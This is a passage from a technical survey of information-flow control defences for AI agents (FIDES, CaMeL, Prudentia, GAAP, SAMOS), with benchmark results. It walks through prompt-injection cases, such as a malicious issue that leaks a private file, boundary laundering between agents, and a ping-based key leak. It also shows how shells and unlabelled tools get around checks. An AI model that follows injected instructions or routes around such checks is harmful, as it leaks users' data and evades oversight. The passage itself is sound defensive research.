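| files in a public repository | untrusted | public |
| files in a private repository | trusted | private |
| issues | always untrusted | same as the repository |
| releases | trusted | private if the repository is private or any release is a draft |
| security alerts | untrusted | always private |
| list of collaborators | trusted | always private |

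GitHub trusts private files because only collaborators can add them. That trust is misplaced if a collaborator pastes in a customer's complaint or copies a library from elsewhere, or if an attacker takes over a collaborator's account. Hidden instructions in such a file reach the agent with a trusted label, so the agent's context stays trusted. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams lets an agent in a trusted context post without comparing readers, so one wrong integrity label can also remove the confidentiality check.

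GitHub labels public files as untrusted because outsiders can propose changes to them. But someone with write access has to accept each change, and in a well-run project that person reviews it first. When an agent maintains such a project, its context becomes untrusted as soon as it opens the project's own code, and it can't use any tool that requires a trusted context. FIDES lets developers allow specific tools by name to run in untrusted contexts, and the agent's developers will be tempted to do this for the blocked tools. Those tools would then also run after the agent has read a stranger's issue.

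GitHub uses different labels elsewhere. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that controls what agents see when they run automated jobs in a repository. It has five integrity levels:

1. merged: changes that the project has accepted
2. approved: content from owners, members and collaborators
3. unapproved: content from outside contributors
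4. none: content from anonymous users and users with no history
5. blocked: content from users the project has banned

The five-level scheme gives an accepted file in a public repository its highest level, and an issue in a private repository at least the "approved" level. The GitHub server labels both untrusted. The five levels seem the better guide for public files, because whether a repository is public determines who can read a file but is weak evidence of who wrote or checked it. The server's rule is safer for private repositories, since a collaborator may paste a stranger's text into an issue.

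System Z showed that a security review has to cover everything that can change a label. In GitHub's automated jobs, a maintainer can raise a stranger's comment to approved by giving it a thumbs-up emoji, if the project has turned that feature on. GitHub Next also acknowledges that if an attacker took over a maintainer's account, comments from that account would count as approved.

### Tools that nobody has labelled

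By default, FIDES treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public. The system therefore blocks when in doubt about integrity but not about confidentiality, although Microsoft describes the default as failing closed. If an unlabelled tool reads the payroll, FIDES treats the payroll as public, and the confidentiality check will not stop the agent from posting it in a comment.

The most restrictive default label would be untrusted and user identity. It would prevent that leak, but a single call to an unlabelled weather tool would then stop the agent from posting anything in public for the rest of the session, unless someone declassified the forecast, which was never secret. After this had happened a few times, exempting the tool would seem sensible.

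APPA instead treats unknown as a separate value, not as a midpoint between trusted and untrusted. An APPA label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of permitted readers and t is a level of trust. Combining two labels gives (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)). The system also keeps a list, U, of sources whose labels are unknown. When the agent reads unlabelled data, the system adds the source to U and leaves the known label unchanged.

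The agent can keep working until it tries to do something that depends on a missing label. The system then runs a cast, which is code the developers registered in advance to determine a source's label. Each cast has a ceiling, the most permissive label it may return. If there is no suitable cast, or the cast fails, the system blocks the action.

Suppose the agent's known readers are {Alex, Priya}, and it then reads a customer record through an unlabelled tool. It can summarise the record straight away. When it tries to email the summary to Priya, a cast looks up who has access to the record and returns {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The intersection is {Alex, Priya}, so confidentiality doesn't prevent the email from being sent. If the customer database is down, the email has to wait.

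The most restrictive default would also have blocked the email, but getting past that block requires a deliberate release, whereas an unknown label requires only a lookup. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that casts never make the known label more permissive. They also prove that any action APPA allows would have been allowed if every tool had been fully labelled, provided that no cast returns a label more permissive than the correct one. Casts are therefore trusted code, but the ceiling limits the harm from a bad one. For example, a cast whose ceiling is company staff might expose a record to the wrong colleague but not to the public.

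The evaluation covered 6,600 runs with three models. It used AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks based on common attacks on agents, and Bench-Corp, which has 20 longer office workflows. The researchers compared APPA with two FIDES configurations that they set up themselves.

| Result | AgentThreatBench | Bench-Corp |
|---|---|---|
| APPA, tasks completed | 64.2–76.7% | 87–91% |
| APPA, successful attacks | 0 of 720 | 0 of 600 |
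| FIDES configurations, tasks completed | 24.2–74.2% | 36–46% |
| FIDES configurations, successful attacks | 0–30.8% | 26–35% |

With enforcement off, 30.0–39.5% of the attacks succeeded on Bench-Corp. But the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES in general, because the configurations had no rules for several things that Bench-Corp tests, such as sending a document to exactly the right recipient.

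One FIDES configuration also shows the effect of an incomplete list of sinks, since it didn't check data going from the agent's memory to the user. With ordinary prompts, it completed all 150 memory tasks, while APPA completed 71. When the prompts encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in data, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded.

The results don't show how much unknown labels and casts contributed. APPA also suggests ways around a block and can send a temporary copy of the agent to read risky material. These features account for much of APPA's usefulness. With one of the models, removing the suggestions cut completed Bench-Corp tasks to 35.0%, and removing the temporary copies cut them to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case.

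### Common labelling failures

Labels can be too coarse. If one result of a GitHub search comes from a private repository, the server labels the whole list private. The reason given in its documentation is that the agent receives the list as one block and can copy any part of it anywhere. Labelling each item separately helps only if the scaffold keeps the items apart, which FIDES can do by withholding the untrusted ones from the main model. Developers can look for labels that are too coarse by running FIDES with enforcement off and reading the log of what it would have blocked.

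The same GitHub rule is slightly too loose for empty results, which it labels public because they contain no repository data. If a search for a rumoured merger returns nothing, for example, the empty result still reveals that none of the private repositories searched mentions it, which is an implicit flow in Denning's sense.

An MCP server can supply the labels meant to constrain it, so it can describe a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. Under the protocol, scaffolds should therefore not rely on annotations unless they trust the server, and labels in `_meta` need the same caution. A scaffold can accept strict labels from any server, because a server that labels its own output untrusted or private can at worst cause unnecessary blocks. It should accept permissive labels only from servers it already trusts.

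Developers can also describe their tools wrongly without meaning to deceive anyone. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the written descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code and found mismatches in 9.93%. One example is a weather tool that also saves the user's query and reports it to an analytics service. Most mismatches were less worrying, and typically the description claimed more than the tool could do. A language model made the comparisons, so the figure is approximate, and the study didn't test annotations directly. But a developer who labels tools from their descriptions will repeat these mistakes in the labels.

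Data can lose its labels when an agent saves it to memory. *Ghost in the Agent (2026)* describes an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast to memory and retrieves it three days later while drafting an operations report. If the memory stores only the text, the forecast comes back without its label. Integrity labels can be lost the same way. An attacker's email can plant an instruction in memory that does nothing until the user asks about something sensitive in a later session. According to *MemLineage (2026)*, the original FIDES design has this gap because it discards labels at the end of each run.

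The remedy is to store a label with each memory. *Trojan Hippo Bench (2026)* makes that label permanent and applies it to any session that retrieves the memory. It proves that, with this rule, an attacker who can only send emails can't trigger a protected action in such a session. *PerMIT (2026)* never edits a stored memory, so changing how much the agent trusts a memory requires a new entry, which leaves a record of the change.

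*AgentKernel (2026)* warns that a single label for everything in a session, though simpler, soon becomes untrusted and secret, which makes most of the memory unusable. Files have the same problem, and other programs can also copy or rename them. ADEPT-50 could keep a label on every file because it controlled the whole machine. An agent's scaffold usually doesn't, so it should treat any file whose label it can't find as unlabelled, even if the agent wrote it.

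## Tracking labels through the agent and checking each tool call

In an ordinary program, a tracker can trace which inputs go into each result because the code shows every assignment. A language model has no such record, so the safe assumption, as with Alex's note to Marco, is that every output depends on everything in the context.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the Microsoft paper that introduced FIDES, turned this assumption into rules for the scaffold. Here ⊔ means the least upper bound, which Denning wrote as ⊕:

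- When a message enters the context, context label := context label ⊔ label of the message.
- When the model requests a tool call, the call and each of its arguments take the context label.
- When the tool returns, its result takes the labels of the call, the arguments and all the data the tool may have read, joined with ⊔.

Before running a tool call, the scaffold checks it against the tool's policy. An integrity policy permits the call only if the call's label is trusted. A confidentiality policy, which applies to tools that send data, permits the call only if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it. A tool can require a particular one of these policies, both, or at least one. In their tests, Costa and colleagues used the integrity policy for bank transfers and hotel bookings. They let the agent send an email if the call satisfied either policy, so a request made in a trusted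 context could release confidential data, as in Microsoft's Teams example.

### A public issue and then a private file

Microsoft's example of a malicious public issue illustrates these rules. A user asks the issue-sorting agent to reply to new issues. One issue contains an instruction to paste a configuration file from a private repository into a comment, and the model follows it.

| Step | Context label afterwards |
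|---|---|
| The agent receives the user's request | trusted, public |
| It reads the stranger's issue | untrusted, public |
| It reads the private file | untrusted, private |
| It tries to post the file as a public comment | call blocked |

The scaffold lets the agent open the private file because reading it sends no data outside. The file has a trusted label, but the result is labeled untrusted because the agent's context was already untrusted when it chose which file to open. The comment then fails the confidentiality policy because the public may not read the file. Checking the labels stops the leak even though the attack fooled the model completely, so the scaffold doesn't need to detect the injection.

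The same rules also block harmless work. Suppose the issue is an honest crash report, and the agent opens the private file to check a setting. It then tries to post a comment confirming the bug. The comment contains nothing from the file, but it is labeled private, so the scaffold blocks it. The agent can't comment on any later issue in that session either, because the context label never goes down.

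This is label creep, and the order of the steps affects how much harm it does. The agent could have posted its thanks before opening the file. Starting a new session for each issue would keep one file from blocking all later replies. But neither change helps when the agent has to check the file before it can answer an issue.

### The Dual LLM pattern

In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which uses two models to keep the context label low. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools that could do damage.

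*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of some meeting notes sent to an employee. The privileged model requests the notes, but the scaffold stores them in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The privileged model then has the quarantined model summarise that variable's contents and gets back the name of a second variable, which it passes to the email tool. An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary but can't change the recipient or make the agent call another tool.

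### How FIDES hides and reveals data

FIDES builds on Willison's pattern. Its planner, which corresponds to the privileged model, works in a loop and can choose its next step after each result. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the label of each part with the context label. If a part would raise the context label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the rest. In an email, for example, the planner might see the date but not the subject or body. By making this distinction, which Willison's pattern doesn't, FIDES can show the planner more without weakening the guarantee.

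The planner can pass a variable as an argument without reading its contents. FIDES fills in the contents just before the call and uses the variable's own label for that argument. A policy can therefore require both the decision to send a message and the recipient to be trusted, but allow an untrusted message body.

Some tasks need more than passing variables along. The planner then has two further tools:

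- `query_llm` sends a question and some variables to an isolated model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, labelled with the context label joined with the labels of all the variables used.
- `inspect` shows the planner what a variable contains and raises the context label accordingly.

The planner can also restrict the isolated model's answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no, or one word from a list. Constrained decoding enforces this by preventing the model from generating anything else. FIDES records the format in the label. A policy can then treat an untrusted yes or no differently from an untrusted paragraph, because such a short answer leaves very little room for an attack.

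Costa and colleagues work through a request to read the top three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting:

1. The planner fetches the emails, which go into a variable.
2. It asks the isolated model whether they contain a meeting request, with the answer limited to yes or no.
3. It inspects the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the isolated model to extract the details in the format that the calendar tool expects.
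5. It passes those details to the calendar tool without reading them.

Strictly, the context is untrusted after the third step, because an attacker's email could have determined the answer. The calendar call passes the check only if the policy has an exception for yes-or-no answers.

FIDES can also allow the honest reply in the GitHub example. It stores the private file in a variable, so the planner can still post a public thank-you after fetching the file. If the planner puts that variable into the comment, the argument is private and the scaffold blocks the call. But if the planner has to read the setting before deciding what to write, the context becomes private and the scaffold blocks the reply as before.

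### CaMeL and plans written as code

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the privileged model commit to a plan before any tool runs. The model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program. For the issue-sorting agent, the program might look like this:

```
issue = read_issue(41)
kind = ask_quarantined_model("bug or question?", issue)
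if kind == "bug":
    post_comment(41, "Thanks, we have logged this bug.")
```

No line in this program opens a private repository, and the stranger's issue can't add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only follow paths in a plan made from trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which of those paths the agent takes, which they call branch steering. For example, the stranger could get a question logged as a bug.

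A fixed plan doesn't protect the data that moves through it. If the user asks the agent to send a document to an address found in an email, the plan is what the user wanted, but an attacker may have supplied the address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from, which other values it depends on and who may read it. The interpreter checks these records against a policy at every tool call. It can refuse to send an email, for example, if any argument derives from private data that the recipient may not see.

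Writing the whole plan in advance rules out some tasks. For example, a planner can't write a complete program for doing everything on a to-do list until it has read the list. FIDES lets the planner read the list, which raises the context label, while CaMeL does not let tool results add steps to the plan. CaMeL also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, because the program has to process results that the model hasn't seen.

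*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) relaxes the fixed plan and uses a type checker to enforce the rules. The agent writes programs in Haskell, a language whose types record what a program may do as well as what kind of value it returns. In the paper's main example, an agent compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of a type called `Trusted`, which the agent can obtain only by fetching records from DBLP. If a program tries to write an invented entry, the type checker rejects it before it runs.

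A program can also call the agent again with its results so far, and the agent then writes another program under the same restrictions or stricter ones. This allows the step-by-step flexibility that CaMeL lacks, and Zhou and colleagues report that their system completes more tasks than CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. The guarantee requires the scaffold to be written in the same typed language, so developers would have to rewrite most existing agents.

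### What the checks cost on AgentDojo

AgentDojo tests agents in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary user tasks. Attackers' goals, such as sending data to an outsider, arrive as injected instructions in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues compared an ordinary agent, the same agent with a context label and policy checks, and FIDES. They ran each test five times. These are the percentages of user tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

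| Model and design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, context label | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, context label | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

The context label alone makes the agent nearly useless on Slack, where it constantly reads other people's messages. FIDES recovers much of the loss, but with o1 it still completes about 23 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, averaged over the four settings. FIDES compares least favorably with the context label alone in travel, where the policies let many tools run in an untrusted context. Hiding the data therefore gained nothing there and gave the model more chances to mix up its variables.

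Many of the remaining failures occur because the policy works as intended. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. Once the planner has read the file, the context is untrusted and the policy blocks the payment. The policy can't distinguish this from an attack using the labels alone. The right sequence of calls depends on what the agent reads in 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks, but in only 5.0% of the office work tasks.

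The attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary GPT-4o agent. With its policies switched off, FIDES allowed 21, because the planner sometimes read a hidden variable and then followed instructions in it. With the policies on, none succeeded against either protected design. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers examined them by hand and rejected them. They rejected cases where the policy had blocked the call but the benchmark counted the attempt, or where the attack did only what the policy allowed.

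The zero result shows that the checks worked, but it doesn't test the labelling. The researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive in data labelled trusted. Developers don't know in advance where attacks will come from. The tested version of FIDES also left out constrained decoding, so the results don't show how well short, fixed-format answers work.

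Peters-Gill and colleagues report that, in the original AgentDojo evaluation, CaMeL was much more secure than several defences that rely on the model's behaviour, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop from defences like FIDES and CaMeL higher, at up to 30% on the benchmark.

### Planning with the labels in view

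In an ICLR 2026 paper, Kolluri and colleagues object to how these losses are measured. An agent with flow control fails a task whenever the scaffold blocks a necessary call, while the unprotected agent can make any call. But products such as GitHub Copilot already ask the user to approve most consequential calls, so a fair comparison should also count the approvals each design requires.

They also noticed that the planner in FIDES isn't given the policies it has to satisfy. It may read a hidden email it doesn't need, which may cause its next call to be blocked. Their agent, Prudentia, adds the policies to the tool descriptions and keeps the planner updated on its context label. Before reading a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

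Before reading a piece of data, Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse it. If a harmless email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls separately. The planner skips the question when it has no consequential calls left to make. Prudentia uses the same enforcement code as FIDES.

With GPT-5, the four designs gave these results on AgentDojo:

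| Design | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with any number | Approvals or endorsements across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow control | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Context label | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia working alone thus completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent with a person approving its calls. But the planner has to be good enough to use the extra information. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without help than FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%) and needed about three times as many approvals. It also cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as the agent with only a context label, although the researchers had not tried to reduce the cost.

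These AgentDojo runs don't measure security, because the researchers assumed that the policies would catch every attack and that a person would refuse any harmful call. They did measure attacks in WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model, but never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. But the user tasks were easy for this kind of design, because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post and never needed to read what strangers had written.

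### When one agent instructs another

Many products have an orchestrator agent that assigns work to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested such a system and found that CaMeL doesn't protect it, even when every agent runs CaMeL.

The system had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked it to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had left an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator handled this text as untrusted data, and their plans didn't change. The orchestrator then put the summary, with the instruction still in it, into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats messages from the orchestrator as coming from its user, so its privileged model treated the injected instruction as part of the request and wrote a plan with an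 extra line that emailed the data to the attacker.

The researchers call this boundary laundering. Passing through the message channel endorsed the untrusted text, although nobody had decided that it should. They also prove that if a system has more than one agent and any tool that returns untrusted data, and the agents can combine their tools freely, then some user request will break control-flow integrity.

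Multi-CaMeL splits each message into an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and variables, which are hidden from that model. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their provenance when they move between agents.

To test it, they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models in each configuration:

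| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got through CaMeL in individual agents used boundary laundering. The experiments had no policies on data, so they tested only whether attackers could change the plan. In the bottom row, GPT-5.5 resisted all of AgentDojo's standard attacks with no outside defence, so those attacks can no longer show whether flow control adds anything for that model. The researchers point out that attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every frontier model in larger tests.

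On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents, using CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. These results exclude 29 tasks that were impossible as written.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

All these designs keep the rule that an output depends on everything the model read, and are meant to limit what it reads. Other researchers question that rule. If the private file had no real effect on the thank-you comment, the comment could keep a public label.

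Siddiqui and colleagues took the most cautious approach in 2024, which they call permissive information-flow analysis. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the system looks for a smaller set of messages that would produce a similar response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response can have a lower label because the model did not read the rest. This keeps most of the original guarantee, but the guarantee no longer covers the choice of messages. That choice depends on the whole context, so hidden data could still influence what the system leaves out.

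RTBAS, a 2025 system from Zhong and colleagues, estimates which parts of the context influenced a response. It uses either the model's attention scores, which indicate how strongly the model weighted each part of its input, or another language model's judgment. The model produced the response from the full context, so either estimate can be wrong. If the estimate misses the influence of private data, that data can go out with a public label and pass the policy check.

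*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the estimate a firmer mathematical basis. A model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF, short for Geometric Information Flow, calculates how small changes to one passage's embeddings would change the probabilities of the next word. If the probabilities barely change, little information flows from that passage into the output.

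The calculation combines three matrices. J describes how the model's internal state responds to small changes in the passage, W converts that state into a score for each possible word, and F measures how much a change in the scores alters the probabilities. Together they give

M = JᵀWᵀFWJ

If M has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … and τ sets the size of the changes, the estimated flow is

GIF = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ)

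Large eigenvalues correspond to changes in the passage that show up clearly in the output. In one example, an agent screens job applicants against written criteria. An unqualified applicant has hidden an instruction in his CV telling the agent to recommend him at a salary of $200,000. Of the flow into the recommendation, GIF attributed 82 bits to the hidden instruction, 27 to the hiring criteria and 16 to the neutral text around them.

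The researchers have a machine-checked proof that the true flow is at most GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0, where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. So the estimate doesn't understate the flow when the changes are very small. But an attacker can replace a whole paragraph, and the proof doesn't cover changes of that size. It also covers only the model on which GIF was calculated. Štorek and colleagues found in experiments that estimates from a small model often carry over to one up to 200 times larger, though no theorem supports this. Such transfer would make GIF usable with commercial models whose internals are secret.

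GIF also needs a threshold. Even the neutral text contributed 16 bits, so a rule that counted any flow at all would bring back label creep. On AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, GIF caught nearly all the violations and did better than attention scores. It worked well as a filter that selects passages for a language model to judge. But it doesn't provide the same kind of guarantee as the context label, since an attacker can keep trying until a passage falls below the threshold.

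### What the guarantees leave out

Even the strict systems guarantee less than noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy. For any sequence of steps the agent might follow, running those steps from two starting states that differ only in their secrets must produce stored data that looks the same to someone who sees only public data. Because the steps are the same in both runs, the definition doesn't cover anything an observer learns from which steps the agent took.

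Suppose a plan closes a public issue if the reporter's name is on a private list of customers. The call that closes the issue contains no private data, but anyone who sees the issue close learns that the reporter is a customer. This is Denning's implicit flow. Costa and colleagues chose not to cover implicit flows because doing so would mean forbidding almost every public action once any tool might have read a secret. Their model also excludes leaks through timing and the size of network messages.

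Flow control doesn't ensure that an answer is true. An attacker can write an email that makes the isolated model return an empty summary, and FIDES will deliver that summary to the right person with the correct untrusted label. One AgentDojo attack makes a travel assistant tell the user that a certain hotel is gorgeous and well worth a visit. No policy blocks this sentence because it sends no secrets and triggers no tools. In the meeting example, the attacker can choose the time and the guests. A stricter policy could require trusted arguments as well as a trusted call, but the agent could then never create an event from an outsider's email.

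The guarantees of Kolluri and colleagues, like those of FIDES and CaMeL, also depend on the assumption that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. An attacker who hides instructions in a tool's description can therefore reach the planner directly.

A planner can make a bad decision without reading anything untrusted. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the dates and amounts, which were trusted, and hid the descriptions. The planner saw a large payment, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without finding out what the payment was for. The context was still trusted, so the policy allowed the change, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

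## Choosing where the checks run

A flow rule applies only to data that passes through the point where software checks it. Suppose the issue-sorting agent's comment tool rejects private data, and the developers then give the agent a command shell so that it can run the project's tests. From the shell, the agent can run GitHub's command-line program, which also posts comments, so it can now post private data without going through the comment tool's check.

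The missing property is complete mediation, which means that every request has to pass the check. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, developers can split the checks between several places, such as a tool gateway and a network proxy, as long as the checks together cover every action that matters and the agent can't go around them. There are four main places to choose from:

| Place | What the check can observe | What it can't observe | What it has to trust |
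|---|---|---|---|
| inside the agent loop | each tool call, its arguments and the labels of everything the model has read | what a tool or script does once it is running | the scaffold, the labels, the limits set for each tool |
| a gateway between agent and tools | calls to the servers registered with it, and their results | the rest of the model's context; the shell and other built-in tools | the gateway, the labels for each tool, usually the tools themselves |
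| an execution environment that runs the agent's plan | every value in the plan, its origin and the branches that depended on it | what outside services and other programs do with the data | the interpreter, its databases, the tool descriptions, the user's answers |
| the operating system | files and network connections used by any program in the sandbox | whose data a program is sending, and who may read it | the kernel or virtual machine, the network proxy, every permitted service |

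### Inside the agent loop

In Microsoft's Agent Framework, FIDES runs as middleware, code the framework executes before and after every tool call. When the model requests a call, the middleware compares the context label with the tool's limits. If the call breaks a limit, the middleware returns an error or asks the user, depending on the configuration. Otherwise, the tool runs, and the middleware updates the context label from the result. It also hides untrusted parts of the result from the model unless the developers have turned that off.

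GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental mode that keeps a context label in the same way. The mode's built-in policies cover only selected tools from GitHub's MCP server, and Microsoft says the mode doesn't yet support other MCP servers. So a developer who connects a mail server shouldn't expect the mode to check outgoing mail.

The scaffold is the best place to track labels because it builds the model's context and has access to everything that goes into it. But it can't track data once a tool starts another program. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, explains that a scaffold can inspect a command before it runs but can't observe or control the process the command starts. Attackers use this gap to reach a restricted tool through a permitted one.

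Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once had a gap of this kind. It asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, a network test command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that `ping` performs.

### At a gateway

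Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, presents a gateway called SAMOS. The user lists the gateway in the scaffold's configuration file instead of the real tool servers, and the gateway offers their tools as a single list. The tool's developer or an administrator gives each tool two labels, high or low, one for the data it reads and one for the places it writes to. The gateway then handles each call as follows:

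1. The scaffold sends the call to the gateway.
2. The gateway compares the tool's labels with the level of the current session, which starts low unless the user sets it high.
3. If the policy permits the call, the gateway forwards it to the server. Otherwise, it rejects the call.
4. After the call, the gateway updates the session's level.

Tools can also have five optional annotations, which cover their use of the network, files, environment variables, other programs and software libraries. A policy can use these to let confidential data reach a low tool only if that tool has no access to files or the network.

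The evaluation consists of one attack on one server, the malicious GitHub issue described earlier. SAMOS blocked it. Ntousakis gives no figures for attack success rates, completed tasks or delays, so the result shows only that the design can stop this attack.

SAMOS also blocked the attack earlier than FIDES does. It refused to let a session that had read a public issue open a private repository, while FIDES permits the reading and blocks the public comment. Under the SAMOS policy, an agent that needs to check a private setting before answering an honest crash report can't open the file. The policy also requires the gateway to know which repositories are private, but GitHub's file-reading tool works on both public and private ones. Ntousakis suggests having the tool return a label with each result, or splitting it into a public tool and a private one.

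Microsoft's open-source gateway adds labels and policies to servers that have none. For each tool, someone has to describe the format of its results, write a Python function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy. The gateway evaluates policies on request from the scaffold, so the scaffold still seems to be responsible for blocking calls.

An administrator can use a gateway to apply one policy to many agents without changing their scaffolds. However, the gateway never receives shell commands, or files that the user pastes into the chat. SAMOS also starts a new session each time the scaffold connects to a server. If the scaffold reconnected mid-conversation, the new session would start at the low level even though the model's context still held private text.

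A gateway may also receive only part of a call. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts MCP, describes gateway rules that can examine only the first part of a long request, so they would miss a forbidden value further on. If the gateway can't evaluate a rule that denies certain requests, it lets the request through. The foundation recommends rules that state what a request must satisfy, because the gateway then rejects the request if it can't evaluate the rule.

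SAMOS assumes tools behave as labelled. Adam, Lu and colleagues, in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, object that agent applications currently have to blindly trust the documentation of other people's tools. They propose analysing each tool's code to find out what it does, then running the tool in a sandbox that checks its actions against a policy.

### In an environment that runs the agent's plan

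GAAP, which Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, introduced, has the model write a plan before acting, as CaMeL does. It protects personal data such as passport numbers, and counts the company that provides the model among the outsiders. Users therefore have to keep private values out of their prompts. They write "my date of birth", and GAAP looks up the date in a local database. When a user asks the agent to check in for a flight:

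1. The model writes a plan, in which each instruction is either a tool call or an if-statement.
2. GAAP runs the plan and labels each value with the private data it came from, such as "date of birth" or the path of a file.
3. Before calling the airline's service, GAAP works out who would receive each argument and checks whether the user has permitted it.
4. If the user hasn't decided yet, GAAP asks, and it stores the answer unless the user allows the disclosure only once.
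5. After the call, GAAP logs what it disclosed. If the airline later returns a confirmation, GAAP labels it with the passport number, since the confirmation may contain it.

GAAP also covers implicit flows, which Costa and colleagues left out of FIDES. If a private value decides which branch the plan takes, every instruction until the branches rejoin carries that value's label. A refused call returns a labelled error and the plan continues, so an attacker can't learn the secret by watching whether the agent stops.

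Unlike CaMeL, GAAP lets the model revise its plan. The current plan can send chosen results back to the model if the user permits the model's provider to receive them. Every call in the next plan then carries the labels of those results.

The guarantee depends on annotations rather than on the model. These annotations state who receives each of a tool's arguments and which of them the tool may later return. Stanley and colleagues consider the annotations trustworthy because anyone could audit an open-source collection of them, but that helps only if people do the audits. If a server has no annotations, GAAP assumes that it may return everything it has received.

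One annotation exempts the file system, so it can receive all private data without GAAP asking the user. GAAP's log preserves the labels when the agent reads a file back through GAAP, but a backup program that uploads the same file doesn't check the log. GAAP also doesn't cover coding agents, because the shell scripts they write are hard to analyse. Nor does it protect integrity, so an injected instruction could still make the agent cancel the flight if this disclosed no private data beyond what the user had permitted.

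Stanley and colleagues tested seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol. All seven succeeded on some tasks against an ordinary agent. Five succeeded on some tasks when a second model judged each call, and five got past Conseca, in which an isolated model writes the policy. GAAP blocked every attack. The researchers assembled the test themselves and didn't measure CaMeL's protection, so the results don't establish which plan-based system is safer.

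GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as the ordinary agent and 10% fewer on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks take more unexpected turns. It failed two more of the researchers' own 20 tasks than the ordinary agent did. Some plans contained instructions that turned out to be wrong. For example, one plan forbade a second attempt at a purchase, but the shop then asked for a one-time code and a retry.

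The extra planning raised the cost of running AgentDojo and AgentDyn from $28.25 with the ordinary agent to $80.78 with GAAP, and the average time per task from 28 seconds to 188. These runs assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so they don't show how many tasks a refusal would have stopped.

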